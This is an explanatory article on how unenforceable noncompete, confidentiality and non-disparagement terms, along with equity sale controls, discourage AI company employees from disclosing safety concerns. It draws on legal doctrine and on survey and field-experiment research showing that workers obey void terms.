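# How Unenforceable Contract Terms Discourage AI Employees from Disclosing Safety Concerns

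## What is an unenforceable contract term, and what do AI employees sign?

An unenforceable contract term is one that a court would not uphold, either at all or for the conduct in dispute, even though both sides signed it. Such terms are common in employment contracts. Some bar workers from joining a competitor where the law doesn't allow that restriction, and some forbid talking about the employer in language broad enough to cover a report to the police. A term with no legal force can still change what people do, because most people take the contracts they sign at face value, as Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out in *Deterring Unenforceable Terms*.

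In 2024 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, apologised for exit paperwork that made departing staff choose between promising never to criticise the company and losing equity they had already earned. People who build AI systems may know of dangers that outsiders cannot see. If they keep quiet because of a contract term that no court would enforce, the public is not warned.

### How a signed term can fail to bind

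Courts presume that a contract is binding, and adults may sign away most of their rights. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that courts often follow, a term is unenforceable if legislation makes it so, or if a court finds that a public policy against it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. In *The Puzzling Persistence of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, Sullivan starts from this rule and asks why employers keep using terms that are unenforceable under it.

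The clearest cases are terms that a statute makes void, meaning that they have no legal effect whatever the parties signed. One example in California is the noncompete, a promise not to join or start a competing business for a time after leaving a job. With a few exceptions, California's *Business and Professions Code section 16600* makes any contract void to the extent that it restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business, and in employment this applies however narrowly the employer drafts the restraint. A companion provision, *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 16600.5*, applies wherever the employee signed and forbids employers to put such a term in a contract. Many contracts also include a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the agreement in force if one part fails. In a note on an Ontario case, Doorey reports that the court held that such a clause cannot save a term that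 a statute has voided.

When no statute specifically addresses a contract term, a judge has to weigh it against public policy, and the result is harder to predict. According to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research group LawAI, courts sometimes refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a genuine whistleblower. An employee deciding whether to report a concern cannot be sure that a court would protect them.

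A term may also be overbroad, meaning that part of it is lawful but it restricts more than the law allows. Outside California, this is the usual problem with noncompetes. Most states enforce them if the period and the area are reasonable, according to *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a guide for employers by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw. When a noncompete goes too far, courts in some states narrow it and enforce the rest, which lawyers call blue-pencilling. California's courts refuse to do this, according to the guide's 2023 edition. Sullivan collected 52 federal trial-court rulings from 2006 in which an employer sought an urgent order to enforce a noncompete, a confidentiality clause or a ban on soliciting clients or staff. The courts refused the order in 26 cases and granted everything the employer wanted in only 13, a quarter of the total. In the other 13 they granted something narrower,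 typically because the clause was overbroad. The sample is small, and some refusals had nothing to do with whether the clause was valid. Where courts blue-pencil, an employer risks little by overreaching, since the court will usually still enforce the lawful part.

Finally, a promise may be unenforceable because the employer gave nothing in return for it. Common-law courts enforce exchanges, so each side has to provide something of value. Metro's *anything goes with job contracts*, a newspaper column on Canadian employment law, describes an employee who accepted a job offer and then had to sign more forms on arriving at work. The Ontario Court of Appeal held the forms unenforceable because the employer had offered nothing new in return.

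A California noncompete is void, with a few statutory exceptions, so it cannot stop an employee from joining a competitor. A confidentiality agreement, usually called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, is a promise not to reveal specified non-public information, and it is typically valid in part. It helps protect trade secrets, which LawAI defines as information that has economic value because it is secret and that the company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. An engineer who takes a rival's training methods to a new employer breaks a promise that courts will enforce. But the same engineer may report a suspected crime to the authorities. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. California's labour code separately forbids employers to retaliate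 against workers who report violations to the government. The same contract term can therefore be enforceable against one disclosure and unenforceable against another, and its wording doesn't show which.

No court checks whether a term is enforceable when the employee signs it. A judge considers a term only after a dispute has reached court, and most terms never get that far. If the worker obeys, the employer has nothing to sue over. If the worker disobeys, an employer who knows the term is weak has good reason not to sue, because, as Sullivan observes, a ruling against the term would correct the misunderstanding that makes it useful. An employer can also sue and then drop the case before judgment. If the employer loses, the judge disregards the term, which leaves the employer no worse off than if the contract had never included it. Wilf-Townsend finds no general penalty in American law for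 including an unenforceable term, although some statutes, like California's on noncompetes, do penalize it.

So unenforceable terms stay in contracts. Wilf-Townsend cites a study of about 170,000 Philadelphia leases in which more than half of those outside the housing-subsidy rules contained at least one unenforceable term. Businesses have even kept using liability waivers after a court refused to enforce those same waivers in their own cases. Some of these terms are copied from old forms. Whatever the motive, anyone reading an untested term has to guess whether it is enforceable, which is hard because the answer changes over time, varies by state and depends on the facts of the case. The contract may also specify that another state's law governs it.

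### What an AI employee signs, from hiring to departure

Restrictive terms also appear outside the employment contract. *The Fine Print* (2026), a guide for workers by the law firm Outten & Golden, lists offer letters, handbooks, first-day forms and severance agreements among the documents that can contain them. Three sets of documents matter most for staff at an AI company. The example clauses below are invented and shorter than real ones.

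*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose internal safety test shows that its new model, with some coaxing, will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its own employees think are easy to get around, releases the model, and publicly misrepresents the test results. An engineer who worked on the test knows all this.

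**The hiring confidentiality agreement** comes with the job offer or on the first day, when very few people would walk away over the wording.

> *Employee shall not, during or after employment, disclose to any third party any non-public information about the Company's research, products, business or personnel.*

This clause forbids the engineer to give the test results to anyone outside the company, including a journalist, a regulator, or even a lawyer whom the engineer wants to ask about the clause. It has no carve-out, which is wording that exempts certain disclosures, such as reports to the government. Read literally, it covers both the model's code and the evidence of the danger. A company may not intend this. LawAI suggests that some companies adopt very broad NDAs out of caution, and that these still deter whistleblowers.

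The hiring papers may also contain a noncompete:

> *For twelve months after leaving, Employee shall not work for, advise or found any business that develops artificial intelligence.*

A noncompete restricts changing jobs but not speech, so it would not stop an engineer from going to a regulator. It is relevant here because researchers have studied noncompetes far more closely than NDAs, so much of the evidence on whether people obey unenforceable terms comes from their decisions about changing jobs.

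**The equity documents** set out the employee's share in the company. The employee earns this equity in instalments under the pay agreement, and the part already earned is called vested equity. Shares in a private company are hard to sell because there is no public market for them, so staff depend on occasional sales that the company arranges, often called tender offers. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, reports that employees of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have cashed out US$14 billion.

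> *The Company may in its sole discretion decide which holders take part in any sale of shares.*

As written, this forbids nothing, and the engineer may talk to anyone the other documents allow. But it lets the company impose a financial loss without suing. A former employee whose savings are in such shares may worry that giving a critical interview will mean exclusion from the next sale. Knowing that a judge would strike down the promise not to criticise does little to ease that worry.

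The last contract is the **separation agreement**, which the company offers when an employee leaves. The employee usually receives money or equity in exchange for making promises and giving up any legal claims against the company. The promise that has caused the most trouble at AI companies is the non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, even with true and public facts.

> *Employee shall not at any time make any statement that disparages the Company, its products or its leadership.*

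If the engineer leaves and writes an article arguing from published documents alone that the company's account of its testing is not credible, the NDA does not apply because the article reveals no secret. The non-disparagement clause still forbids the article, and the words "at any time" make the ban permanent. What the company offers in return for the promise also matters. Severance pay is something new, but if the company offers only to let the employee keep equity they already own, it has arguably given nothing in return.

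Employees may sign such terms at different stages of their employment. Many employees at Google DeepMind's London laboratory signed a non-disparagement clause as a condition of being hired, according to Washington Post reporting relayed in Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026). Google has replied that it does not enforce the restriction against former staff and has changed its terms for new hires, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026).

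### Why the silence matters, and where it comes from

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful conduct because they fear the consequences. The NDA has this effect if it discourages the engineer in the example from taking the test results to a regulator, which the engineer has a legal right to do. Preventing the engineer from posting the model's code online doesn't count, because the law allows the contract to forbid that. A chilling effect can occur without any threat from the employer, since reading the clause, or just remembering having signed it, may be enough.

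Outsiders have reason to care because they have few ways to learn about a model's risks except from employees. Bullock and Arnold argue that the people who helped to create a model are often the only ones with the information and expertise to recognise its risks. They point out that even in finance, which is far more regulated, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. When they wrote, in mid-2025, American law required almost no safety reporting from AI developers. That has begun to change, notably with California's SB 53, which since January 2026 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. But the companies write those documents themselves. In the cyberattack example, only someone who saw the test would know that the published account is false.

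AI also differs from areas such as tax fraud because much of what might worry an insider breaks no law, or none that anyone could confidently name beforehand. Many whistleblower protections cover only reports of violations, so an engineer who reports a frightening but possibly legal test result has less protection than an accountant who reports a forged invoice. SB 53 protects some reports of catastrophic risk, but far from every safety concern.

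An AI employee with a safety concern may stay silent because of an unenforceable contract term, an enforceable one, or something that isn't in any contract. A remedy for one of these causes may have no effect on the others.

An unenforceable contract term can still keep an employee silent. For example, an engineer might decide not to call a regulator because of a clause that a court would not apply to that call. Nobody has a legitimate claim to this silence. In principle, the engineer would make the call if they knew the law and trusted it, or if the contract had never included the clause.

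Enforceable terms also keep employees quiet, and some of that silence is desirable. A rule that let any employee disclose anything about an advanced model would let companies obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring one person, and LawAI warns that publishing the details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* describe AI companies turning to trade-secret litigation against competitors and former employees. Telling employees that some of their contract terms are unenforceable does not release them from the enforceable ones, and would mislead them if they thought it did.

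Employees may also stay silent for reasons outside the contract. They may fear being fired or becoming known as troublemakers in a small industry, feel loyal to colleagues, or suspect that no official would act on a report. In practice, these pressures can be hard to separate from the contract's clauses. *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026) describes a case in which the company alleged a breach of confidence but did not need a court to impose the penalty, which was dismissal.

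Equity is the most awkward case because the non-disparagement clause may be unenforceable while the company's power to choose who sells shares is valid. A former employee who follows the clause to avoid being excluded from the next sale would have the same reason to keep quiet if a court struck it out, because the company would still control who can sell.

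## Do workers obey terms that courts would not uphold?

Many workers obey terms that courts would not uphold, at least when the term is a noncompete. In a 1960 review of the law, Harlan Blake wrote that for every noncompete that reached a court, thousands more held back employees who respected what they had signed, even where the restriction was too severe for any court to uphold. Evan Starr, a management scholar at the University of Maryland, quotes the passage in a 2023 brief for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. Starr and his co-authors have produced much of the evidence on whether Blake was right.

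Noncompetes suit this kind of research because the law on them differs so much between states. Engineers in California and Massachusetts can sign the same noncompete, which is void in California but may well be valid in Massachusetts. If people obeyed only because a court might make them, the clause should deter the Massachusetts engineer from joining a competitor and have no effect on the California engineer.

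### A national survey

Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020), in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, used a nationally representative survey of 11,500 people in the American labour force to compare workers with and without noncompetes. Those with noncompetes changed jobs less often, and when they did move, they were more likely to go to a firm that did not compete with their old one. Both patterns appeared in states that enforce noncompetes and in states that don't.

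The researchers then examined whether noncompetes reduced job changes by preventing offers or by leading workers to decline them. They found no sign that noncompetes kept rivals from recruiting or workers from looking. In the survey, people with noncompetes searched for jobs, heard from recruiters and received offers much as other people did, but they responded to the offers differently. Employees with noncompetes often named the clause as an important reason for turning down a competitor, and according to Starr's 2023 brief they did so at similar rates whether or not their state would enforce it.

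Employees were most likely to give this reason if they expected a lawsuit or thought a court would enforce the clause. About 70% of employees in states that don't enforce noncompetes mistakenly believe that their state does, according to a review on the legal site Jotwell of later work by Prescott and Starr.

None of this proves that the clause caused the behaviour, because employers do not assign noncompetes at random. They use them more in skilled, well-paid jobs, and people in those jobs may stay for other reasons, such as the pay. Employers also tend to combine restrictions. Starr's brief describes research finding that firms typically impose no restrictions, only an NDA, or an NDA together with a noncompete and bans on soliciting clients and colleagues. A survey respondent with a noncompete is therefore likely to have signed the other restrictions too, which makes it hard to tell which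 of them affected the respondent's behaviour.

Looking at offers and acceptances separately deals with part of this problem. If people with noncompetes were simply more settled in their jobs, they should have searched less and received fewer offers, but the researchers found no evidence of either. Workers' own reasons for declining offers also help, though some may have cited the contract when they would have refused anyway. Whatever sets signers apart from other workers is probably much the same in California as elsewhere, so it could explain some of the pattern within each state but can't easily explain why the pattern is so similar across states. The survey is therefore better evidence that enforceability makes little difference than that the clause itself has a large effect.

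Reminders from employers may also explain some of this compliance. In their follow-up study, Prescott and Starr found that firms in states that do not enforce noncompetes were twice as likely to remind a worker of the clause after a competitor made an offer. A worker in California who turns down a competitor may be reacting more to the reminder than to the clause itself, and the survey cannot separate the two effects.

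### A field experiment with 14,000 job offers

In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026) avoided the selection problem by randomizing who was offered a noncompete. In 2023 they worked with two investment firms that had used noncompetes before. The first firm offered short-term work to 13,851 freelance recruiters. They would review eight résumés for a real vacancy and be paid for up to one hour, at either $25 or $60 an hour.

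Every contract contained an NDA. Some had no noncompete. Others had one on page seven of eight, where the firm had previously put it, and the job offer email didn't mention it. In the rest, the noncompete appeared in the email and on page one, and the recruiter had to sign separately beneath it.

The job was only an hour's work, but the clause barred the recruiter for six months from any competing business anywhere in the United States. The fields it covered included finance, technology, healthcare and publishing. A court would have had good grounds to refuse to enforce it as overbroad, even in a state that enforces noncompetes. The clause was nevertheless realistic. The researchers collected more than 50 real examples of broad noncompetes for temporary workers and contractors, including a three-year one for a summer intern.

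About four weeks after the recruiters finished, the second firm wrote to offer them $27 or $62 an hour to help fill a similar vacancy. About four weeks after that, the first firm sent its former recruiters a reminder of the NDA they had signed and of the noncompete, if they had one, as employers often do when people leave. Two days later, the second firm wrote again to say it was still interested. The first firm had agreed beforehand never to sue anyone over the NDA or the noncompete.

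Recruiters could turn down the first job, so those who signed a noncompete were partly self-selected. But the contracts were offered at random, so the researchers could compare people by the contract they were offered and then adjust for how many accepted it, a method known as instrumental variables. The table gives the resulting estimates for recruiters who worked for the first firm. The top row is the share with an open contract at the second firm, and the other rows are differences from it.

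| Contract with the first firm | Before the reminder | After the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| No noncompete | 64% | 39% |
| Noncompete on page one | 6 points higher | 12 points lower |
| Noncompete on page seven | 5 points higher | 20 points lower |

Before the first firm reminded people of the noncompete, the differences were small enough to be chance, so the researchers could not detect any deterrent effect, even on people who had signed the clause separately. After the reminder, the clause deterred roughly a third of those who had signed it on page one and half of those who had signed it on page seven. Outside experts had predicted that the page-one clause would deter people from the start.

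Few people had read the clause on page seven. Half of those who opened the contract spent about two seconds on that page, and a third skipped it altogether. Those who skipped it probably first learned of the noncompete from the reminder. They also provide a useful check, because reading the clause could not have influenced their decision to sign. Among them, people whose contracts contained the clause were 12 percentage points less likely to be working for the second firm after the reminder than people whose contracts did not, though this comparison rests on only 314 people.

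The first firm sent the reminder to everyone, so the experiment did not test the reminder as it tested the clause. Something else that changed over those weeks could have made the noncompete start to affect workers' behavior. That is less likely because workers who had skipped over the clause had little reason to act differently until someone told them what they had signed.

Oddly, the hidden clause had the larger effect. The researchers argue that a prominent noncompete drives off the people who take noncompetes seriously. Recruiters who were offered the page-one version were 15% less likely to complete the first job, and those who went ahead may have been the ones who doubted that anyone would enforce it. When the clause was on page seven, people who would have been more cautious had they noticed it also went ahead.

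Recruiters lost income by complying. The second firm's pay also varied at random, so the researchers could calculate how large a pay cut would have deterred as many people as the noncompete did. The equivalent cut was $29 an hour for the page-one clause and $50 for the page-seven clause, which is more than the second firm's average offer. Skippers with the hidden clause earned 14% less from the two firms combined than skippers without it. Records from the platform that handled the contracts showed no sign that people made up the loss with other work there.

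About 43% of the recruiters who received offers lived in states that the researchers classed as not permitting enforcement. Noncompetes were randomly assigned in those states too, so the comparison avoids the survey's selection problem. After the reminder, the clause reduced moves to the second firm in those states, with no meaningful difference from the rest of the country. I think this is the best single piece of evidence that workers obey terms a court would not uphold.

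One flaw in the test is that its contract chose Florida law, which enforces reasonable noncompetes. Even a worker who knew that California voids them could not be sure of being free to leave for a competitor. This provision makes the results harder to interpret, but it is realistic, because employers often put similar ones in their contracts.

In the last phase, the first firm released recruiters from their noncompetes early, in random order, while the second firm advertised another job under a different account. Recruiters who had already been released were 20% more likely to apply than those still waiting. Everyone had received the reminder by then, so this result doesn't depend on comparing behaviour before and after the reminder.

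These results may not apply equally to other workers. A few hours of freelance work is easy to give up, but someone offered a permanent job at twice the salary might risk breaching a noncompete. Recruiters also know more about noncompetes than most people, which could make them either harder to mislead with an unenforceable term or more wary of the legal risk. The effect could also be larger elsewhere, since the second firm recruited these workers openly and nobody was sued. The researchers expect noncompetes to deter more workers where rivals avoid hiring people who have signed them, or where workers see colleagues taken to court.

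### Do employers need the courts?

Employers' behaviour is an indirect test of whether workers obey unenforceable terms. In 2020 Washington State voided noncompetes for workers earning less than $100,000 a year, about 80% of its workforce. An employer could keep a noncompete enforceable for someone earning $99,000 by giving them a small raise. Hiraiwa, Lipsitz and Starr, whose study Starr's brief summarises, found no evidence of such raises in records covering nearly every worker in the state. When they surveyed lawyers in Washington about the reason, the most common answers were that firms generally didn't have to go to court to enforce noncompetes and had other ways to protect themselves.

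The first answer is consistent with workers obeying without a court's involvement. But the raises would also be missing if noncompetes were worth very little to employers at that pay level, whether or not anyone obeyed them.

There is also evidence that the law affects whether workers change jobs. *Written Testimony for the Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship* (Starr, 2019) reports that job changes rose by 12–18% after Oregon banned noncompetes for low-wage workers, and by 11% among technology workers after Hawaii banned noncompetes for them. If void noncompetes deterred workers from leaving as much as valid ones, the bans should have had no effect. They may have worked because employers dropped the clause, or because publicity reached workers and rival firms. Either way, the experiment does not show that enforceability never matters.

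### How many workers have a void noncompete?

*Noncompete Agreements in the U.S. Labor Force* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used the same national survey to estimate that 18% of people in the labour force had a noncompete at the time and that 38% had agreed to one at some point. The think tank American Compass (2026) applies the 18% to the current labour force to get about 30.3 million people. That figure includes people with valid noncompetes as well as those with void ones.

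Noncompetes are no less common where they have no legal force. Starr testified that 19% of workers in the states that do not enforce noncompetes had signed one. In California, where they have been void since 1872, 62% of chief executives and 31% of physicians had signed one, and 20% of hair salons used them. A 2017 survey of employers by Colvin and Shierholz found that 29.3% of California firms imposed noncompetes on all their workers, close to the national figure of 31.8%.

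California has about 20 million people in its labour force, so a 19% share would mean almost four million void noncompetes in that state alone. This figure is rough, since the survey dates from 2014 and California has tightened its law since then.

Estimates of how many noncompetes are overbroad elsewhere are mostly guesswork, because so few reach a judge. Starr thinks that many, and possibly most, noncompetes are unenforceable, since firms give them to whole workforces without asking who knows anything worth protecting. The typical worker with a noncompete is paid by the hour, at a median of about $14. If most noncompetes are unenforceable, the national total could exceed 15 million. Prudential Security made its guards sign a noncompete covering 100 miles, with a $100,000 penalty for breaking it. A Michigan court held it unreasonable in 2019, but the company kept using it with other guards.

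### Is the research too mixed to rely on?

When the Federal Trade Commission proposed a national ban on noncompetes in 2023, opponents called the evidence muddled and accused officials of cherry-picking it. They had some grounds, since *The Incomplete Noncompete Picture* (Bishara and Starr, 2016) had reviewed 24 studies and described the research as "fractured and ambiguous" on several key issues. Starr told the Senate in 2019 that findings on chief executives still conflicted, and that there was some dispute over whether noncompetes encourage firms to invest and train their staff.

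The evidence on wages is disputed. In surveys, workers with noncompetes earn more than workers without them, yet wages fall when states enforce noncompetes more strictly. Starr attributes the survey result to the kinds of workers and employers that use noncompetes, rather than to any effect of the noncompetes themselves. Defenders of noncompetes reply that the studies of state laws also have weaknesses, and that a firm has less reason to train people who can take their skills to a rival.

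Very little of this bears on whether workers obey void terms. Someone can believe that noncompetes are good for training and innovation and also accept that people comply with them even where they are unenforceable. The training argument depends on noncompetes keeping people from leaving. Only the criticism about selection is relevant here. It weakens the 2020 survey for the reasons given above, but not the experiment, which assigned the clause at random.

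A better reason for caution is that so much of the evidence comes from one group of people. Starr co-authored the national survey, the follow-up on beliefs, the Washington study and the experiment, and also wrote the 2023 brief and a 2026 review in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. The review lists the effects of unenforceable noncompetes among the reasons to question how states now handle them. The experiment has some protection against wishful analysis, because the researchers registered the design and main outcomes in advance and report that several results contradicted their expectations. They did not register the instrumental-variables method behind the table above, but a simple comparison of everyone who received an offer does not need that method and also shows a reduction in moves. After the reminder, moves to the second firm were 36% lower among people offered the page-one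 noncompete and 52% lower among those offered the page-seven version. A repeat by an unconnected team, with permanent employees and a contract governed by the law of a state that voids noncompetes, would settle most of the remaining doubt.

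## Why do people obey a term that would not bind them?

A worker may obey an unenforceable noncompete because they think it is valid. A worker who knows it is unenforceable might still obey it because proving that in court costs money, because the employer can punish them without going to court, or because they gave their word. These reasons call for different remedies. Explaining the law to workers can correct a mistaken belief, but it doesn't cover their legal fees or stop an employer from blocking the sale of their shares.

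### Most workers think the term is valid

*Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (Prescott and Starr, 2024) found that about 70% of employees in states that don't enforce noncompetes wrongly believe that their state does. In states that do enforce them, about 75% correctly believe so, according to a Jotwell review of a draft of the article. Employees were about equally likely to believe that their state enforces noncompetes whether or not it does, which suggests that most of those who were right were not relying on knowledge of the law. Employees made the same mistake about their own contracts, even when the noncompete was clearly unenforceable.

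Employers help sustain this mistake with the reminders described earlier. Among similar employees with an offer from a competitor, 71% of those with an unenforceable noncompete had received a reminder, compared with about a third of those with an enforceable one. Workers who wrongly thought that noncompetes were enforceable also searched less for jobs at competitors. This makes them less likely to learn the truth, because a competitor who wants to hire them is one of the few people with a reason to tell them that the clause is void. The national survey described earlier found no such difference in job searching, but it compared people with and without noncompetes, not people with different beliefs about whether noncompetes are enforceable.

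Prescott and Starr conclude that mistakenly believing a noncompete is enforceable probably causes employees to pass up better jobs. The belief also leads them to overestimate how likely their employer is to sue if they join a competitor.

People make similar mistakes about other contracts. Wilf-Townsend describes experiments in which the legal scholar Meirav Furth-Matzkin gave people a lease and asked whether the landlord would have to pay for damage caused by the landlord's own negligence. One version contained an unenforceable clause denying liability. Participants could search the web and had a financial incentive to answer correctly, yet only 32% of those with this clause thought the landlord was liable, compared with 72% of those whose lease didn't mention the question. People with the clause were wrong more often because they treated the lease as a guide to the law.

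Workers' mistakes about the law don't always favour the employer. Sullivan cites a survey of 330 unemployed people in which 89% wrongly believed that the law forbids an employer to fire someone out of personal dislike. In *Legal Promise and Psychological Contract*, Wilkinson-Ryan (2012) argues that people use moral intuitions and social norms to work out what a contract requires. This could explain both mistakes. People may assume that firing someone out of dislike is illegal because it seems unfair, and that a court would stop them from breaking a signed promise because doing so seems wrong.

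On that account, workers should be quicker to doubt a term that seems unfair, but the evidence for this is weak. Furth-Matzkin and Roseanna Sommers found that written terms discouraged people from seeking redress even when they had signed only because someone lied to them about the deal. They call such people "contract formalists", meaning people who give too much weight to what the signed document says.

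### Correcting the mistake only partly helps

Prescott and Starr also ran an experiment in which they told employees whether their noncompete was enforceable. The information changed what employees believed and what they expected to do. But employees who learned that their noncompete was unenforceable still appeared to consider it when deciding whether they would take a new job.

If people obeyed void terms only because they thought them valid, accurate information should have stopped the clause from affecting their decisions. Some employees may not have fully believed what they were told, since a few lines in a survey contradicted a contract they had signed. Others may have believed it and still had reasons to comply. Prescott and Starr mention two in the draft, harm to one's reputation and dislike of breaking a promise. Fear of a lawsuit is another. The experiment shows that the original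 mistake doesn't explain the whole effect, but it cannot show how much of the rest comes from each of these causes.

The experiment also measured intentions rather than behaviour. Someone with a real offer might find the information less reassuring than it seemed in a survey, or might want the job enough to stop worrying about the clause. Either way, laws requiring employers to tell workers their rights are unlikely to undo the whole effect.

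### Winning a lawsuit can be expensive

In the United States, each side in a lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, even if it wins. So even a worker who is certain that a clause is void has a reason to obey it. In *House of Vision v. Hiyane* (1967), the Illinois Supreme Court objected that an unrealistically broad noncompete leaves the employee with "the burden of expensive litigation to ascertain the scope of his obligation".

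Sullivan compares the situation to a game of chicken. If both sides know the clause is void, the employer would waste money by suing, and a court might penalise it for bringing a hopeless case. But the worker has to act first, without knowing whether the employer will back down. The employer may be more optimistic about its chances than the worker's lawyer is. It may also sue out of revenge, or to show other staff that breaking even an unenforceable promise is costly.

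Legal advice doesn't solve this problem. As Sullivan points out, a lawyer can tell a worker fairly cheaply that a clause is unenforceable, but will probably add that the employer might sue anyway and that proving the point would cost money. Sullivan compares this to invalid patents, where legal scholars have argued that fear of a lawsuit can keep a company out of a market even when it strongly believes a competitor's patent is invalid. Such companies can afford good lawyers, so ignorance of the law is a poor explanation for their caution.

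The likelihood of a lawsuit is hard to estimate. Cowgill and colleagues cite a government survey in which 31% of firms that use noncompetes with part-time workers had enforced them in the previous five years. The risk to any one worker is much smaller, because a firm counts towards the 31% even if it acted against only one person.

Fear of enforcement could also explain why, in their field experiment, even the noncompete on page one had no detectable effect until the first firm sent its reminder. The recruiters who had signed that version learned little new about the contract from the reminder, but they did learn that the firm still cared about it. They may not have taken the possibility of a lawsuit seriously until then.

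### Some penalties don't need a court

Without going to court, an employer can refuse a former worker more work, speak badly of them to others in the industry, or leave them out of a share sale. These sanctions can harm a worker who breaks a term that has no legal force, so workers may fear breaking it even when they understand the law perfectly well.

The recruiters in the field experiment also had something to lose in this way, even though the first firm had paid them for only an hour's work. After finishing the task, 97% kept their contract with the firm open, and 26% asked about the next task or said they were ready for it. A recruiter who ignored the reminder might have lost that work even if the noncompete was unenforceable. The experiment did not separate the fear of losing work from the fear of a lawsuit.

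Sullivan suggests that an employee may obey a term to keep a good relationship with the old employer, or to avoid a reputation for ignoring such promises. He cites research by Lisa Bernstein on diamond dealers, who keep their agreements largely because their reputation in the trade depends on it. Reputation probably matters more in a small industry, where the next employer is likely to know the last one.

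For staff at AI companies, the largest penalty outside court may be exclusion from a share sale. The company may be able to exclude them even if its non-disparagement clause is void.

### People feel bound by their promises

Some people would keep a promise even if nobody could punish them for breaking it. In *Moral Judgment and Moral Heuristics in Breach of Contract*, Wilkinson-Ryan and Baron (2009) used web questionnaires to study how people judge someone who breaks a contract. They started from the premise that most people regard a breach as a broken promise and therefore as immoral. In one study, participants punished a deliberate breach more severely than carelessness that caused an identical loss. Contract law generally awards compensation for a breach without adding a punishment for doing it on purpose.

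People can condemn someone else for breaking a deal without losing any money themselves, so Wilkinson-Ryan (2014), in *Demand for Breach*, tested whether people would give up real money to keep a deal. She paired players anonymously in a laboratory. One player promised to split $12 equally if the other gave up a smaller sum to make the $12 available. Once the other player had done so, the first player learned that they could instead spend $10 of the money on a second task. The task would pay the first player between $11 and $30, but their partner would receive $2 instead of the promised $6.

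Of the players who had to choose, 18.6% were willing to break the deal for any profit on offer, and 27.9% would not break it even for the highest payout. The rest, just over half, would break it only if the payout was large enough. Most were therefore willing to give up some profit to keep their promise, even though they could not be sued and their partner would never know who they were.

The stakes were small, and the victim was another person in the same room. There is some evidence that people feel a similar duty to companies when much more money is involved. The legal scholar Matthew Seligman points to the millions of American homeowners who kept paying their mortgages after the housing crisis, although defaulting could have saved them tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. He attributes this to their moral beliefs. Homeowners also had credit records to protect and may not have wanted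 to move, so morality was probably not the only reason.

Companies tend not to share this scruple, according to Seligman. *A Person-Organization Discontinuity in Contract Perception* (2013) reports that people see a breach by an individual as a moral transgression but tend to see the same breach by an organisation as a legitimate business decision. An employer can therefore benefit from a worker's sense of duty without sharing it.

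The moral duty to keep a contract has limits. In the experiments in *Morality, Compensation, and the Contractual Obligation*, most participants did not think it immoral to break a contract if the person who broke it fully compensated the other side. They objected when one side profited from the breach and the other did not. A worker with a noncompete would not normally fit this exception, because they would gain by joining a competitor and pay the old employer nothing.

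These studies looked at ordinary deals, not unenforceable terms, and people may feel less obliged to keep a promise the employer had no right to ask for. The field experiment also gives some reason to doubt that promise-keeping explains much of the obedience to noncompetes. Recruiters whose contracts had the clause on page one had knowingly made the promise, yet the clause deterred them less than it deterred recruiters who had it on page seven. A sense of duty should have made it deter them more, unless the people who take promises most seriously had already turned down the job with the page-one clause.

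### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much of a worker's fear can depend on whether the term is enforceable. Suppose that a former employee of an AI company owns $2 million of its shares and wants to publish a criticism that their non-disparagement clause forbids. A court would almost certainly refuse to enforce the clause. The employee thinks there is a 10% chance that the company will sue. If it does, they expect to spend $200,000 on their defence and face a 5% chance of losing and having to pay another $1 million. They also see a 20% chance that the company will block them from selling their shares, which for simplicity we assume would make the shares worthless to them.

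| What might happen | Chance | Loss | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee has to pay for a defence | 10% | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| The employee loses the lawsuit | 0.5% (5% of 10%) | $1 million | $5,000 |
| The company blocks the sale of the shares | 20% | $2 million | $400,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$425,000** |

Only $5,000 of the total, about 1%, comes from the possibility that a court will enforce the clause. If the employee misunderstands the law and thinks the chance of losing a lawsuit is 70%, the expected cost of losing rises to $70,000 and the total to $490,000. Correcting the mistake would bring the total back to $425,000, a reduction of only 13%.

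The result depends heavily on the shares. For an employee without any, the same mistake raises the expected cost from $25,000 to $90,000, so correcting it removes 72% of the cost. Accurate information should therefore help an ordinary worker with a void noncompete much more than someone whose savings are tied up in the company. An employee whose share sale is only delayed would fall in between.

The calculation may also understate the effect of the mistake, because Prescott and Starr found that people who think a noncompete is enforceable also think a lawsuit is more likely. If the mistaken employee with shares puts the chance of a lawsuit at 30% instead of 10%, the total is $670,000, and correcting both beliefs reduces it by 37%, to $425,000.

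People care about more than expected cost. Someone with most of their wealth in one company's shares may find a one-in-five chance of losing it all much worse than a certain loss of $400,000. The table also leaves out the discomfort of breaking a promise, which for some people would outweigh any realistic sum.

### Why do employers keep using these terms?

An unenforceable term can benefit an employer for any of the reasons above, and including it has very little downside. Sullivan considers several risks that might deter an employer. Workers could refuse to sign or demand higher pay, and the employer could get a bad reputation or lose the chance to have a narrower clause that a court would uphold. He concludes that these risks do little to restrain employers.

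The field experiment supports him on refusals and pay, at least when the clause is hard to notice. Putting the noncompete on page seven had no detectable effect on how many recruiters completed the first job. Only about 1% of those who received an offer tried to bargain over pay, and there was no overall sign that noncompetes made them more likely to do so. A prominent noncompete reduced the number who completed the job by about as much as a pay cut of $12 an hour would have, which gives an employer a reason not to draw attention to the clause.

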